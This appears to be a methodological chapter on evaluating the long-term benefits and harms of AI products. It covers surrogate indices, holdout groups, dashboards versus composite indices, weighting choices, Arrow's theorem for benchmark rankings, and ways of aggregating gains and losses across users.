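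But the safeguards limit how widely the results apply. The advice trial tested GPT-4o with a filter that ordinary users didn't have. It also used a single conversation and a general sample, partly for ethical reasons, so it provides little evidence about people in crisis who talk to a chatbot for weeks. The worst reported harms have occurred in this group, which evaluators may have to study through voluntary surveys and incident records, even though such evidence is weaker.

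A staggered launch avoids some of the unfairness of withholding a product. The university could give version B to a random half of its students in the autumn and to the rest in the spring. That way, nobody loses something they already rely on. But the comparison ends in the spring, so it can't reveal effects that take a year to appear. Whatever the design, the researchers should agree beforehand on what level of harm would make them stop the study, and have someone outside the team check the results partway through.

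### Forecasting from early results

When an outcome is years away, evaluators can use a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts it. The simplest version assumes that an early effect will last. It uses the short-term effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, as the estimate of the long-term effect on the same measure. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls this an "autosurrogate." The estimate can be badly wrong if the effect fades, as the appeal of warm chatbots did.

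Susan Athey and colleagues proposed a more careful method, the surrogate index, which combines several early measurements. An evaluator first needs past data on people whose later outcomes are known. Let *S* be their early measurements, *X* their background and *Y* the later outcome. From these data the evaluator estimates

μ(*s*, *x*) = the average of *Y* among people with *S* = *s* and *X* = *x*.

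The evaluator then runs a short randomised trial of the AI, uses μ to predict each participant's later outcome, and compares the groups:

forecast effect = average μ(*S*, *X*) with the AI − average μ(*S*, *X*) without it.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method:

- Nothing hidden influences both who gets the AI and how they fare, which random assignment ensures.
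- Among people with the same *S* and *X*, knowing who had the AI does not help to predict *Y*. This is the surrogacy assumption.
- *S* and *X* predict *Y* in the trial just as they did in the past data. This is the comparability assumption.

Homework marks show how the method can fail. Suppose that in past cohorts, students scored an average of 0.5 points higher on the exam for each extra homework point. In a four-week trial, an AI assistant raises homework marks by 10 points, so the forecast is a gain of 0.5 × 10 = 5 exam points. The university then waits for the exam results.

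| | Homework | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | 70 | 60 |
| With the AI, forecast | 80 | 65 |
| With the AI, actual | 80 | 57 |

The AI actually lowers exam marks by 3 points. Past students earned high homework marks by practising, which also prepared them for the exam. The AI raised homework marks but removed practice worth 8 exam points, so the forecast gain of 5 points became a loss of 3. Surrogacy fails because a student with 80 on homework can expect 65 in the exam without the AI but only 57 with it. Comparability fails too, since homework marks no longer predict exam marks as they did. Collecting more data on past cohorts would make the evaluator more confident in the forecast without correcting it.

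A better set of early measurements might have corrected the forecast. Suppose the university also gives a short quiz without AI in week four, and past data show that exam marks rise by 0.1 for each homework point and 0.8 for each quiz point. If the AI raises homework marks by 10 points and lowers quiz marks by 5, the forecast becomes a 3-point drop in exam marks (0.1 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −3). Adding the quiz improves the forecast because it measures the skill that the AI might weaken.

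Even with added measurements, a change can improve the early results but worsen the later outcome because it affects people differently. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes this "surrogate paradox". Suppose a chatbot update leads 900 loyal subscribers to spend 10 more minutes a day on it, while 100 wavering subscribers spend 5 minutes less and 20 of them cancel. Average daily use rises by 8.5 minutes, but the company loses 2% of its subscribers. Someone relying on past data would have expected fewer cancellations, since people who use a product more usually stay longer.

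### Checking a surrogate

The most direct way to check a forecast of long-term effects is to wait for some of the real outcomes. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) forecast the effect of a company's decisions on revenue over 18 months, then compared the forecasts with what happened. With more than a month of early data, it could not distinguish the forecast effects from the real ones. Choosing whom to target by early revenue alone, however, did not detectably beat the company's existing approach. The forecasts worked better than early revenue alone, at least for revenue.

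A company with many old experiments can check its surrogate against all of them. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) did this with 200 A/B tests at Netflix and concluded that being able to run more, shorter tests outweighed the loss of reliability. That trade may suit a streaming service, which would lose some revenue from a wrong forecast and could reverse the decision. It is harder to justify when students would lose a year of learning because of the error. A surrogate that predicts whether customers stay is also a poor measure of whether they are better off.

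A new AI product may have no suitable past experiments to draw on, so the vendor can keep a holdout group, a random share of users who go without a feature long after everyone else has it. Suppose the vendor of the study assistant withholds a new "solve it for me" button from 1% of its million users for a year. At one month it publishes a forecast of the button's effect on unassisted skill. At three, six and twelve months it gives both groups the same test without AI and compares the difference in their scores with the forecast.

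The size of the holdout determines what it can detect. For groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the smallest effect that a trial will find with 80% power is

*d* = 2.8 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂).

If a fifth of the users in each group take the test, the vendor compares 2,000 people with 198,000 and can detect an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations. A university that withheld the tool from 5% of its 1,200 students would compare 60 with 1,140 and could detect only effects above about 0.37 standard deviations. It would do better to pool its results with other universities or withhold the tool from half the class.

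Holdout groups become less reliable over time because some people in them will find the same feature in another chatbot, which shrinks the difference between the groups. People who never had the button may also be less willing to take a test about it, so the vendor should pay both groups equally and report how many people in each took part. If the button is clearly helpful or harmful after three months, the vendor would have to justify withholding it from some users, or leaving it with the rest, for another nine months.

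The evaluator can also use the holdout to test the surrogacy assumption, by comparing later results between users who had the feature and users who didn't but had the same early scores and similar backgrounds. If the results differ, the early scores miss part of the feature's effect, as homework marks did. Otherwise, the vendor has a reason to trust the surrogate for similar features. A quiz that predicts the effect of better hints may still fail for a feature that plans the student's revision, because that feature could weaken a skill the quiz doesn't test.

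## Combining several measures into a dashboard, an index or a set of minimum standards

An evaluator who measures skill, mood and free time will often find that some improved while others got worse. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP faced this problem when it chose what countries should report alongside GDP. In May 2026 it proposed a dashboard, a set of 31 indicators shown side by side and not added together. Five cover peace, human rights and the planet, 14 cover current well-being, six cover equity and inclusion, and six cover whether well-being can last. The indicators include healthy life expectancy, the homicide rate and the share of people who felt lonely for much of the previous day.

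The group chose a dashboard because it shows where a country is doing well or badly, and so where its government might act. Nearly half the indicators come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, so most countries can start with data they already have. But the group admits that when one indicator improves and another worsens, a dashboard can't show whether the country is better off overall. The group also counts GDP's narrowness as a strength, since people can easily communicate and compare a single figure.

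The group therefore recommended developing a few headline numbers as well, but its members could not agree on any. They offered two illustrations. One is household disposable income per person, raised in countries where inequality is below a fixed reference level and lowered where it is above. The other makes the same adjustment and then deducts an amount for each shortfall in areas such as health and environmental quality. The hard part is deciding how much income to deduct for a year of bad air. Researchers have estimated what people would trade for a longer life, but for some other dimensions nobody has yet derived weights from people's preferences.

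Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed the published reactions to the proposal and found outside experts similarly divided. Some want a composite index to compete with GDP, while others think that reducing well-being to one figure would defeat the purpose. The World Economic Forum (2026) has published a rival headline measure that combines an improved GDP with an index of living standards. According to Giovannini, Benczur and colleagues, the European Commission supplements its indicators with summary indices.

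### Two assistants with the same average

The university choosing between versions of its study assistant has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose a trial produces these average scores, each out of 100.

| | Assisted work | Later unassisted test | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 90 | 45 | 70 |
| Version B | 80 | 60 | 65 |

A composite index is one number calculated from several indicators by a stated formula and weights. The simplest is the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of three scores is the cube root of their product, which is lower than the arithmetic mean when the scores are uneven. A minimum standard is a level that a product must reach on one dimension, whatever its scores on the others. These methods are all reasonable, but they lead to different choices from the same data.

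| Method | Version A | Version B | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 68.3 | 68.3 | Tie |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 65.7 | 67.8 | B |
| Arithmetic mean, half the weight on assisted work | 73.75 | 71.25 | A |
| Minimum of 50 on every measure | Fails | Passes | B |

Version A leads by 10 points on assisted work and 5 on well-being, and trails by 15 on the unassisted test. With weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ on assisted work, the unassisted test and well-being, A therefore has the higher arithmetic mean whenever

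10*w*₁ + 5*w*₃ > 15*w*₂.

Fleurbaey (2026) argues in *On dashboards and indicators* that the university would still have to weigh the measures against each other if it looked at the three pairs of scores without calculating anything. Anyone who picks A from the dashboard has judged that 10 points of assisted work and 5 of well-being are together worth more than 15 on the test. If the person's decisions are consistent with each other, some formula could reproduce them, so the person has used an index without writing it down.

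Consistency is a strong assumption, since a committee that meets once may judge A and B soundly without any general view of what a test point is worth. Still, the argument shows that a dashboard leaves the weighting to whoever reads it. But Fleurbaey also argues that an index is of little use without its components, because when it falls everybody wants to know why.

### Where the weights come from

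The UN group divides weights into those that come from patterns in the data and those that somebody chooses on ethical or conceptual grounds.

Statistical methods such as principal component analysis summarise data efficiently, but they give the most weight to measures that rise and fall together. Suppose an evaluator combines eight mathematics tests with one test of whether a model lets students think for themselves. Models that do well on one mathematics test usually do well on the rest, so mathematics would dominate the index and the test of independent thinking might count for almost nothing, even though nobody had decided that mathematics matters more. The UN group warns that such methods leave the value judgments implicit.

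Equal weights are easy to explain, but they are less neutral than they seem because the result depends on how the evaluator draws up the list of measures. Suppose the university replaced its well-being score with separate scores for mood and life satisfaction, and A led 70 to 65 on both. The tie would become a lead for A of 68.75 to 67.5, although neither assistant had changed. The UN group calls equal weighting "essentially arbitrary" for similar reasons.

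Panels of experts or members of the public can set weights openly, but the weights then depend on who is on the panel and how the organisers word the question. Statistics lecturers would probably put most weight on the unassisted test, while students with evening jobs might put more on well-being.

Evaluators can also derive weights from the preferences of the people affected. One method asks them what they would trade, and Fleurbaey suggests expressing everything in units of one dimension. Let *a* be the number of unassisted test points that a student would give up for one point of assisted work, and *b* the number for one point of well-being. If version B's other scores serve as the reference level, then

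A's equivalent test score = 45 + 10*a* + 5*b*,

and B's is 60. A student who answers *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1 values A at 55 and should prefer B. One who answers *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 1 values A at 65 and should prefer A. This turns a vague dispute about priorities into a question that people can try to answer, though a student like Amira, who wrongly believes that she is learning, may not know what she is giving up.

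Another method weights each dimension by how strongly it is related to life satisfaction across many people. This avoids asking people to imagine trading one dimension for another. But it values each dimension only by its relationship to life satisfaction, and if students with high marks are more satisfied because their families are richer, the method will give marks too much weight.

### What the Human Development Index trades away

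The best-known composite index is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the UN Development Programme has published since 1990. It combines life expectancy, schooling and income, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Until 2010 the index was their arithmetic mean, so a country could fully make up for a fall in one component with an equal rise in another. In 2010 the programme switched to the geometric mean:

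HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3).

A country that scores 0.9 on health, 0.9 on education and 0.3 on income has an arithmetic mean of 0.7, the same as a country that scores 0.7 on all three, but the first country's geometric mean is only 0.62.

The change also altered how much each component counts, because in a geometric mean an extra point adds more where the score is low. Version A of the study assistant scores 45 on the unassisted test and 90 on assisted work, so one extra point on the unassisted test counts as much as two on assisted work. This rewards a developer for improving the weakest result, which many people would welcome, but the same property had odd consequences in the HDI.

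The economist Martin Ravallion worked out what the new formula implied about the value of living longer, in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012). The 2010 index rescaled income *Y* by its logarithm, starting from a floor of $163 a year, and counted life expectancy *L* from a floor of 20 years. The extra annual income per person that would leave a country's HDI unchanged after it lost one year of life expectancy is then approximately

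*Y* × ln(*Y*/163) / (*L* − 20).

The Human Development Index (HDI) implicitly values an extra year of life at about 50 cents in Zimbabwe, which has an income of $176 and a life expectancy of 47, and at almost $9,000 in Qatar. A poor country whose health system was collapsing could therefore improve its HDI with a little economic growth. Ravallion's main complaint was that few users would realise which trade-offs the index made, rather than that it made any. He preferred a different formula that would still penalise imbalance without producing such extreme values.

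*The HDI 2010* (2011), by Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who had worked on the 2010 report, argues that the index measures what people are able to do and be, so these ratios are not prices on human life. Extra income also expands a poor person's options far more than a rich person's. This is a good reason for the figure to be lower in Zimbabwe than in Qatar, but it doesn't justify 50 cents. The figure was so low mainly because Zimbabwe's income was barely above the floor, where a geometric mean is extremely sensitive to small changes in income. The programme later lowered the floor to $100, a technical change that few readers would notice, but on the same data it would raise the value of a year of life about sevenfold, to about $3.70.

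Evaluators of AI make similar choices when they decide what counts as zero. Suppose the university's unassisted test is multiple choice with four options, so that guessing earns 25. If the evaluator rescales the test so that guessing scores 0, version A drops from 45 to 26.7 and version B from 60 to 46.7. The two versions had tied on the arithmetic mean, but B now leads 63.9 to 62.2, and its lead on the geometric mean grows from about 2 points to 7. An evaluator should publish the floor and ceiling of every scale along with the weights.

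### Letting users set the weights

In 2011 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched its Better Life Index, which scores countries on 11 topics, including housing, jobs, health and life satisfaction. Visitors to the index's website rate the importance of each topic from 0 to 5. A topic's weight is its rating divided by the sum of all the ratings, so changing the ratings can change the order of the countries.

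The same method would suit the study assistant. If Amira rates assisted work 1, the unassisted test 5 and well-being 2, version B scores 63.75 for her and version A scores 56.9. Ben, who only needs the credit, might choose 5, 1 and 4, which gives A 77.5 and B 72. Each student gets a ranking that reflects their own priorities, and the university doesn't have to decide whose are correct.

Even when users set the weights, the designers still choose the topics and how to score them. Each user also gets their own ranking, so if the university can buy only one version, it still has to combine Amira's and Ben's.

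The choice of weights can affect a ranking a lot or a little, depending on the data. Jérôme Kasparian and Antoine Rolland examined every possible set of weights for the Better Life Index in *OECD's "Better Life Index": can any country be well ranked?* (2012). Each of 16 countries came first under some set of weights, but only Canada, Australia and Sweden did so under a substantial share of them. For most pairs of countries, the same one ranked higher whatever the weights, because countries that do well on one topic tend to do well on others.

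The ranking of the study assistants depends on how the three scores are weighted. Version A has the higher arithmetic mean for 55% of all possible weightings, and version B for 45%. The choice therefore depends on what the university values, and a more precise index would not settle it. The 55% figure does not show that A is slightly better, because it includes weightings that nobody would defend. If the same check showed that a third version beat both for 90% of weightings, the university could choose that version without agreeing on its priorities.

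### Minimum standards and people who fall short in several ways

In an average, a strong result can make up for a weak one. The same is true of a geometric mean, although the strong result has to be stronger. With a minimum of 50 on each measure, version A would fail even if it scored 100 on assisted work and well-being. A minimum is appropriate when no other benefit could make up for the loss, as when a chatbot that pleases most users encourages a few to harm themselves. It can be too rigid for ordinary trade-offs, because a version that scored 49 on the test would fail and one that scored 51 would pass, even though the difference might be too small to detect in a trial.

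The level of a minimum standard also needs a reason. The level could be set at a pass mark or at the results of students without the assistant. Suppose students with neither version score 65 on the same coursework, 55 on the test and 65 for well-being. Version A's effects are then +25, −10 and +5, and version B's are +15, +5 and 0. A rule that the assistant must not leave students less able than they would have been without it follows directly from the definition of benefit, and it excludes A because A lowers test scores. Evaluators who want a geometric mean should calculate it for each group's scores and then subtract, because the formula does not work with negative effects.

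So far the standards have applied to averages over all students. Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a method that checks each person against the standards and counts how many they miss. Suppose the university sets four standards for every student: pass the unassisted test, sleep enough, see friends every week and keep up with other courses. The university compares two classes of five students.

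| Student | Standards missed in the first class | Standards missed in the second class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose two classes of five students are measured against four standards, and two students in each class miss each standard. A dashboard would show 40% of students falling short on every standard in both classes. It couldn't show that the misses in the second class fall mostly on the same two students.

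The evaluator next picks a cut-off, say three missed standards, and calculates

*M* = *H* × *I*,

where *H* is the share of people at or above the cut-off and *I* is the average share of standards that those people miss. In the first class nobody reaches three, so *M* = 0. In the second, *H* is 2/5 and *I* is the average of 4/4 and 3/4, or 0.875, so *M* = 0.35. With a cut-off of two, the first class has more people in difficulty (60% against 40%), but *M* is still higher in the second (0.35 against 0.30) because they miss more standards each. The result depends on the cut-off, so evaluators should report more than one.

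The Global Multidimensional Poverty Index uses this method with ten indicators in more than 100 countries. *Beyond GDP* (Alkire, Evans and Foster, 2025) describes how Bhutan adapted it to measure well-being. Bhutan's index has 33 indicators in nine domains and sorts people into levels of happiness by the weighted share of indicators on which they have enough. Someone who reaches 77% counts as "deeply happy", so nobody needs to have enough on every indicator. In 2022, people in some of the country's poorer regions had higher well-being than those in prosperous towns, partly because their communities were stronger. A threshold below 100% would suit Ben, who could fail to learn statistics and still count as doing well.

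Alkire and colleagues compare dashboards, composite indices and counting on eight criteria, and conclude that only counting meets them all. This is unsurprising, since they wrote the criteria themselves and two of the three invented the method. But dashboards and composite indices do fail one important criterion, that a measure should reflect the same person's situation on several dimensions at once. Counting has drawbacks too. The evaluator needs every measurement for every person, so they can't combine an exam from one sample with a mood survey from another. Counting also ignores improvements among people below the cut-off, such as student 3 in the second class. And the evaluator still has to weight the standards, unless missing sleep and failing a test count the same.

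### How AI benchmarks combine their scores

Hilliard and colleagues used geometric means in the Flourishing AI Benchmark so that strength in one area could not hide weakness in another. They first take the geometric mean of three scores within each of the seven dimensions: one for fixed-answer questions, one for written advice on that dimension, and one for how well advice on other subjects reflects it. They then take the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores.

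A geometric mean lowers the overall result sharply when one score is very low. On character, GPT-4o mini scored 6 for fixed-answer questions, 85 for written advice and 82 for advice about other subjects. The arithmetic mean of these scores is 58, but the benchmark's geometric mean is 34. The difference is small when scores are less extreme. o3 scored 43 on faith, but its overall score of 72 was only one point below the arithmetic mean of its seven dimensions. If its faith score had been 5, the geometric mean would have fallen to about 53 and the arithmetic mean to 68. The method therefore guards against near-total failure on a dimension, but a model can still lead the table with one weak result. A school that considers one dimension essential would need a minimum standard for it.

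Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested how much the ranking of the ten models in ImpactBench depends on the weights. In their main calculation, they weight every conversation equally, which gives more influence to the source benchmarks with the most metrics. Two of these, the Stanford Taxonomy and KORA, supply 52% of the metrics on harmful behaviour. When they weighted each benchmark equally instead, the combined share of these two fell to 8%. GPT-5.6 Luna dropped from second to fourth at avoiding harm, while GPT-5.6 Terra stayed first. The ranking on desirable behaviour did not change.

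Neither calculation is the correct one. The number of metrics reflects how finely each contributor divided a subject, which has little to do with the subject's importance. But if every benchmark has equal weight, one with a single harmful behaviour counts as much as one with 109. Terra's first place at avoiding harm seems fairly secure, but Luna's second place does not.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also removed one benchmark at a time. Terra led Luna on desirable behaviour by only 0.2 percentage points, and leaving out either KORA or the Stanford Taxonomy reversed that lead. Its lead on avoiding harm held whichever benchmark was removed. A reader who saw only the final table would not know which lead was more reliable.

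Even a stable overall ranking can be a poor guide for a particular buyer. GLM-5.2 came ninth of ten on desirable behaviour overall but first on a benchmark of support for creative work. On ImpactBench's public website, Luna gets a B− overall and an F for promoting learning and skill development. The learning grade is more relevant than the overall grade to a university choosing a study assistant.

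### Ranking models without a common scale

Some evaluators avoid comparing scores from different benchmarks and combine only the rankings. This seems safer, since nobody has to decide whether five points on a mood scale equal five on an exam. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951, in work on voting, that every such method has a flaw. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent overall ranking and also meet these conditions:

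- If one option is ahead on every measure, it is ahead overall.
- The order of two options depends only on how the measures rank those two, and not on what else is in the comparison.
- No single measure decides every result.

The condition about other options is the one that usually fails in practice. Suppose the university ranks its two assistants on each measure and adds up the ranks, with the lowest total winning. Version A comes first on assisted work and well-being and second on the test, so it wins with a total of 4 to Version B's 5. The vendor then enters two more versions, each worse than B on every measure.

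| | Assisted work (rank) | Unassisted test (rank) | Well-being (rank) | Total of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 90 (1) | 45 (4) | 70 (1) | 6 |
| Version B | 80 (2) | 60 (1) | 65 (2) | 5 |
| Version C | 70 (3) | 50 (3) | 60 (3) | 9 |
| Version D | 65 (4) | 55 (2) | 55 (4) | 10 |

Now B wins, although neither A nor B has changed and nobody would buy C or D.

Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt applied Arrow's theorem to AI benchmarks in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), treating models as candidates and tasks as voters. They studied 18 benchmarks, some that combined scores and others that combined rankings. The more differently a benchmark's tasks ranked the models, the more easily irrelevant changes altered the overall ranking. This is a problem for evaluations of benefit, which need varied measures because learning, mood and friendship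 don't always improve together.

Arrow's theorem does not apply to averages of scores on fixed scales, because scores contain more information than ranks. Version A's arithmetic mean stays at 68.3 regardless of the other entrants. But the evaluator must then justify treating a point on one scale as comparable to a point on another, a judgment that ranking was meant to avoid. The order of A and B can also still depend on the other entrants if the evaluator rescales each measure so that the worst entrant scores 0 and the best scores 1. A leads B by 0.67 to 0.33 when only those two are compared, but B leads A by 0.76 to 0.67 when C and D are included.

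The theorem is a weaker objection when the measures mostly agree, because most reasonable methods of combining them will then put roughly the same models near the top. In ImpactBench, the typical benchmark's ranking of the models on desirable behaviour had a correlation of 0.73 with their performance on the other benchmarks. But models that did well elsewhere tended to do worse on the financial benchmark, which had a correlation of −0.57, and a combined score hides this.

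### Which form suits which decision

| Decision | Suitable form |
|---|---|
| What to repair in a product | Dashboard |
| Which of two or three products to buy for everyone | Dashboard, with the chosen trade-off in writing |
| How many products compare, or how one changes every month | Composite index, published with its components |
| Which product to use oneself | Index with weights set by the user |
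| Whether a product causes a loss that no gain could make up for | Minimum standards |
| Who is struggling in several ways at once | Counting missed standards for each person |

These forms work well together. The university could first exclude any version that leaves students less able than they would have been without it, then compare the rest on a dashboard. It needs no index if only one version passes, but if ten do, an index will help it draw up a shortlist, and the dashboard will show each shortlisted version's weaknesses.

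The evaluator should fix the weights, scales and minimums before seeing the results, because a team that already knows the scores of A and B can find a defensible formula that puts either one first. After the results are in, the evaluator should recalculate the ranking with other plausible weights and with one measure removed at a time, as Archiwaranguprok and colleagues did. If the same product ranks first every time, a single ranking is a fair summary.

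Fleurbaey recommends that countries publish several indices, each with its own dashboard and based on a different view of what matters, because people who disagree about values cannot be expected to accept one number. When the winner changes, the university might do the same, with one index that gives most weight to lasting skill and another that gives most weight to well-being and finished work. Lecturers and students who agree about what the assistants do could then see that they disagree about the purpose of the course.

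## Adding up gains and losses across people

An evaluator can score one person by weighting skill, mood and free time. Scoring a thousand people also requires deciding how one person's gain compares with another's loss. Anyone who reports an average has decided, often without noticing, that a gain for one person cancels out an equal loss for another.

Suppose a companion chatbot has 1,000 users. Over a year, 990 of them gain 0.2 points of life satisfaction on a 0–10 scale, while ten become absorbed in it and lose 3 points each. The gains total 990 × 0.2 = 198 points and the losses 10 × 3 = 30, so average life satisfaction rises by 168 / 1,000 = 0.168 points even though ten users are much worse off.

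The losses would outweigh the gains only if each lost point counted more than 198/30 = 6.6 times as much as each gained point. An evaluator can publish this break-even figure beside the average so that readers can judge whether the losses deserve that much weight.

### Three rules for the same thousand people

Utilitarians add up everyone's well-being, *w*:

total = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ.

By this rule the chatbot does good. The economist John Harsanyi defended the plain sum by imagining a choice behind a veil of ignorance, where you have an equal chance of being anyone. A person facing a 99% chance of gaining 0.2 points and a 1% chance of losing 3 can expect to gain 0.168 points. If all 1,000 users would accept that gamble, it seems odd to refuse it on their behalf.

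The main objection is that enough tiny benefits can outweigh any harm to one person. Hart points out that this is true even when each benefit is only being spared a fleeting itch. Harsanyi's argument is also much less appealing once users know something about their own risk. Suppose all ten losers came from a group of 50 people with a history of severe depression, and the other 40 gained 0.2 each. The group lost 22 points overall, or 0.44 per person, so its members would have good reason to refuse.

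Prioritarians give extra weight to people who are badly off. They add up *g*(*w*) instead of *w*, where *g* rises more and more slowly as *w* increases, so that a point matters more to someone at 2 than to someone at 8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) traces the view's prominence to Derek Parfit, who discussed a family choosing where to live. In the suburb, a healthy child would be at 25 and a seriously ill child at 9. In the city, near treatment, they would be at 20 and 10. The suburb has the higher total, but many people would choose the city because the ill child needs the smaller gain more.

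The amount of extra weight is left open, and it greatly affects the result for the chatbot. The table shows the weight of each lost point relative to each gained point, assuming the 990 people rise from 7 to 7.2.

| The ten harmed users | *g*(*w*) = √*w* | *g*(*w*) = −1/*w* |
|---|---|---|
| Fall from 7 to 4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Fall from 4 to 1 | 1.8 | 12.6 |

Only the last figure exceeds 6.6, so mild priority doesn't change the verdict, and strong priority reverses it only if the ten people were already struggling. An evaluator who records changes but not starting levels can't apply this rule.

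Nebel and Stefánsson show in *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution* that even a modest priority for the worse off can have extreme consequences. Suppose that, at every level of well-being, you would rather leave two people equal than have one gain 1 point and the other lose 0.9. The weight on an extra point must then shrink by at least a tenth for every 1.9 points that people rise, so even limitless gains add up to a finite amount. You must therefore refuse to let one person lose 8 points, however much the other would gain. The problem is less pressing on a 0–10 scale, where nobody can gain more than ten points, but it is still a reason not to choose *g* by its results in small cases.

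A third approach limits what small gains can justify. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two common judgments. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save that one person rather than spare any multitude a very minor harm. His principle, which *On Limited Aggregation* sets out in steps, adds up only the claims that are strong enough relative to the strongest claim on the other side. In a simplified form that looks only at the size of the gain or loss, a claim of size *s* counts if

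*s* ≥ *c* × *S*,

where *S* is the strongest competing claim and *c* is a cut-off. With *c* = 1/5, a gain of 0.2 is too small to set against a loss of 3, so the chatbot fails however many people enjoy it. With *c* = 1/20 the small gains count again, and the total returns to +168.

Pooling data can reverse this rule's result. Suppose two universities each compare versions A and B of an assistant, with *c* = 1/5.

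| | Better off with A | Better off with B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First university | 10 students, by 0.5 each | 3 students, by 1.5 each | A, by 5 to 4.5 |
| Second university | 1 student, by 5.5 | 1 student, by 5 | A, by 5.5 to 5 |
| Both together | The ten small claims no longer count | All four claims count | B, by 9.5 to 5.5 |

*Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* accepts that views of this kind cannot avoid such reversals but denies that the reversals are devastating. They are still awkward for an evaluator, who would have to explain why A was better at each university but worse across the two combined.

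A fixed floor, such as "nobody may fall below 4", is simpler to apply. But it gives someone just below the line absolute priority over any number of people just above it, even when that person would lose almost nothing. Any product with millions of users will also have some who fall below the floor. A workable limit has to be a rate, such as no more than one user in 10,000 losing 3 points because of the product.

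The choice among the three rules matters only when protecting the ten would reduce the gains of the other 990. If the developer can protect the ten without reducing those gains, for instance by offering them a daily limit, all three rules favour doing so. Finding out who the ten are may therefore be more useful than deciding how much their losses should count.

### Finding the people behind the average

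Mondal and Bhardwaj want results reported for each combination of user, goal and context, and call aggregation "itself a form of concealment". The evaluator should choose these combinations, like the scores, before seeing the data, so that chance differences aren't mistaken for findings.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) reports a preregistered comparison of native and non-native English speakers. The 644 participants wrote metaphors, some with ideas supplied by AI. The AI's ideas raised ratings for novelty and surprise by 4.8 points out of 100 among native speakers and by 0.8 among non-native speakers, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. Among non-native speakers, the AI's ideas raised ratings only for roughly the lowest-rated fifth.

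An effect can be clear in one group and unclear in another by chance, so the evaluator should test directly whether the effect differs between the groups. Detecting a difference in effect between two equal halves of a sample requires about four times as many participants as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

The evaluator should also report how many people got worse by more than measurement error could easily explain. A common threshold is

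1.96 × SD × √(2(1 − *R*)),

where SD is the standard deviation of the scores and *R* is their reliability, the share of the variation that reflects real differences between people. With an SD of 2 and a reliability of 0.8, someone has to drop about 2.5 points to count.

This count would not reveal the chatbot's harm. Among 1,000 people whose lives had not changed, noise would make about 25 appear to drop that far. Among the chatbot's users, about 24 would appear to, because the small gain keeps some of the 990 from crossing the line by chance, and noise hides about three of the ten real cases. If the evaluator averaged five answers from before the trial and five from after it, and kept the line at 2.5 points, the count would include about eight of the ten and almost nobody else. The evaluator would still need a comparison group, because people's lives also change for other reasons.

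Rarer harms may not appear in a trial at all. If a harm strikes a fraction *p* of users, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the "rule of three":

highest rate still compatible with no cases ≈ 3/*n*.

A trial of 1,000 people with no cases of harm therefore still allows a rate of 3 in 1,000, which would be 300,000 people if a product had 100 million users. Showing that a harm affects fewer than one user in 10,000 takes a trial of about 30,000 people with no cases. Even at the chatbot's 1% rate of harm, 37% of trials with 100 users would have no cases.

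The rule assumes that the evaluator would recognise every case and that participants resemble the eventual users. Trials often exclude people in crisis, who may be at most risk. When the harm also happens without AI, as depression does, the evaluator has to look for cases beyond the usual number, which requires a comparison group and usually far more people. A statement that "no serious harms occurred" should always come with the number of people studied and the rate of serious harm that a study of that size can't rule out.

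### People who never used the product

The 1,000 scores also leave out non-users affected by the users' decisions. Suppose the chatbot takes its users' side in arguments at home, and 300 partners each lose 0.6 points. Including their combined loss of 180 points changes the total from +168 to −12, although no user's score has changed. Non-users can also gain, such as when a chatbot persuades a user to apologise to them.

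An evaluator can measure these effects by asking every participant to name a partner, friend or close colleague before random assignment, and then surveying both people. Naming the person beforehand prevents users from picking whoever is still on good terms with them. Assigning AI to whole classes or teams, as the university could with its seminar groups, also captures effects on people who never open it.

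Some losses fall on no particular person. Denton and colleagues cite researchers' speculation that people who get answers on demand may contribute less to shared knowledge. A company could test this by giving an AI assistant to a random half of its teams and counting the useful additions each team makes to the company's internal guides.

### When ideas become more alike

Scoring each piece of work separately cannot detect a loss of variety, because variety is a property of the whole collection. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. They randomly assigned each writer to have no AI help, the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or the option of up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI.

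| Compared with writers without AI | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness, such as potential to become a book | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to other stories in the same group, on a scale of 0 to 100 | +0.87 | +0.72 |

The increases in similarity amount to about a tenth of the whole range found among the stories written without AI, though they look tiny. Less creative writers gained most from the AI's ideas, and the most creative gained little. Each writer therefore had a reason to use the AI, or at least no reason to avoid it, while readers as a whole got a narrower range of stories.

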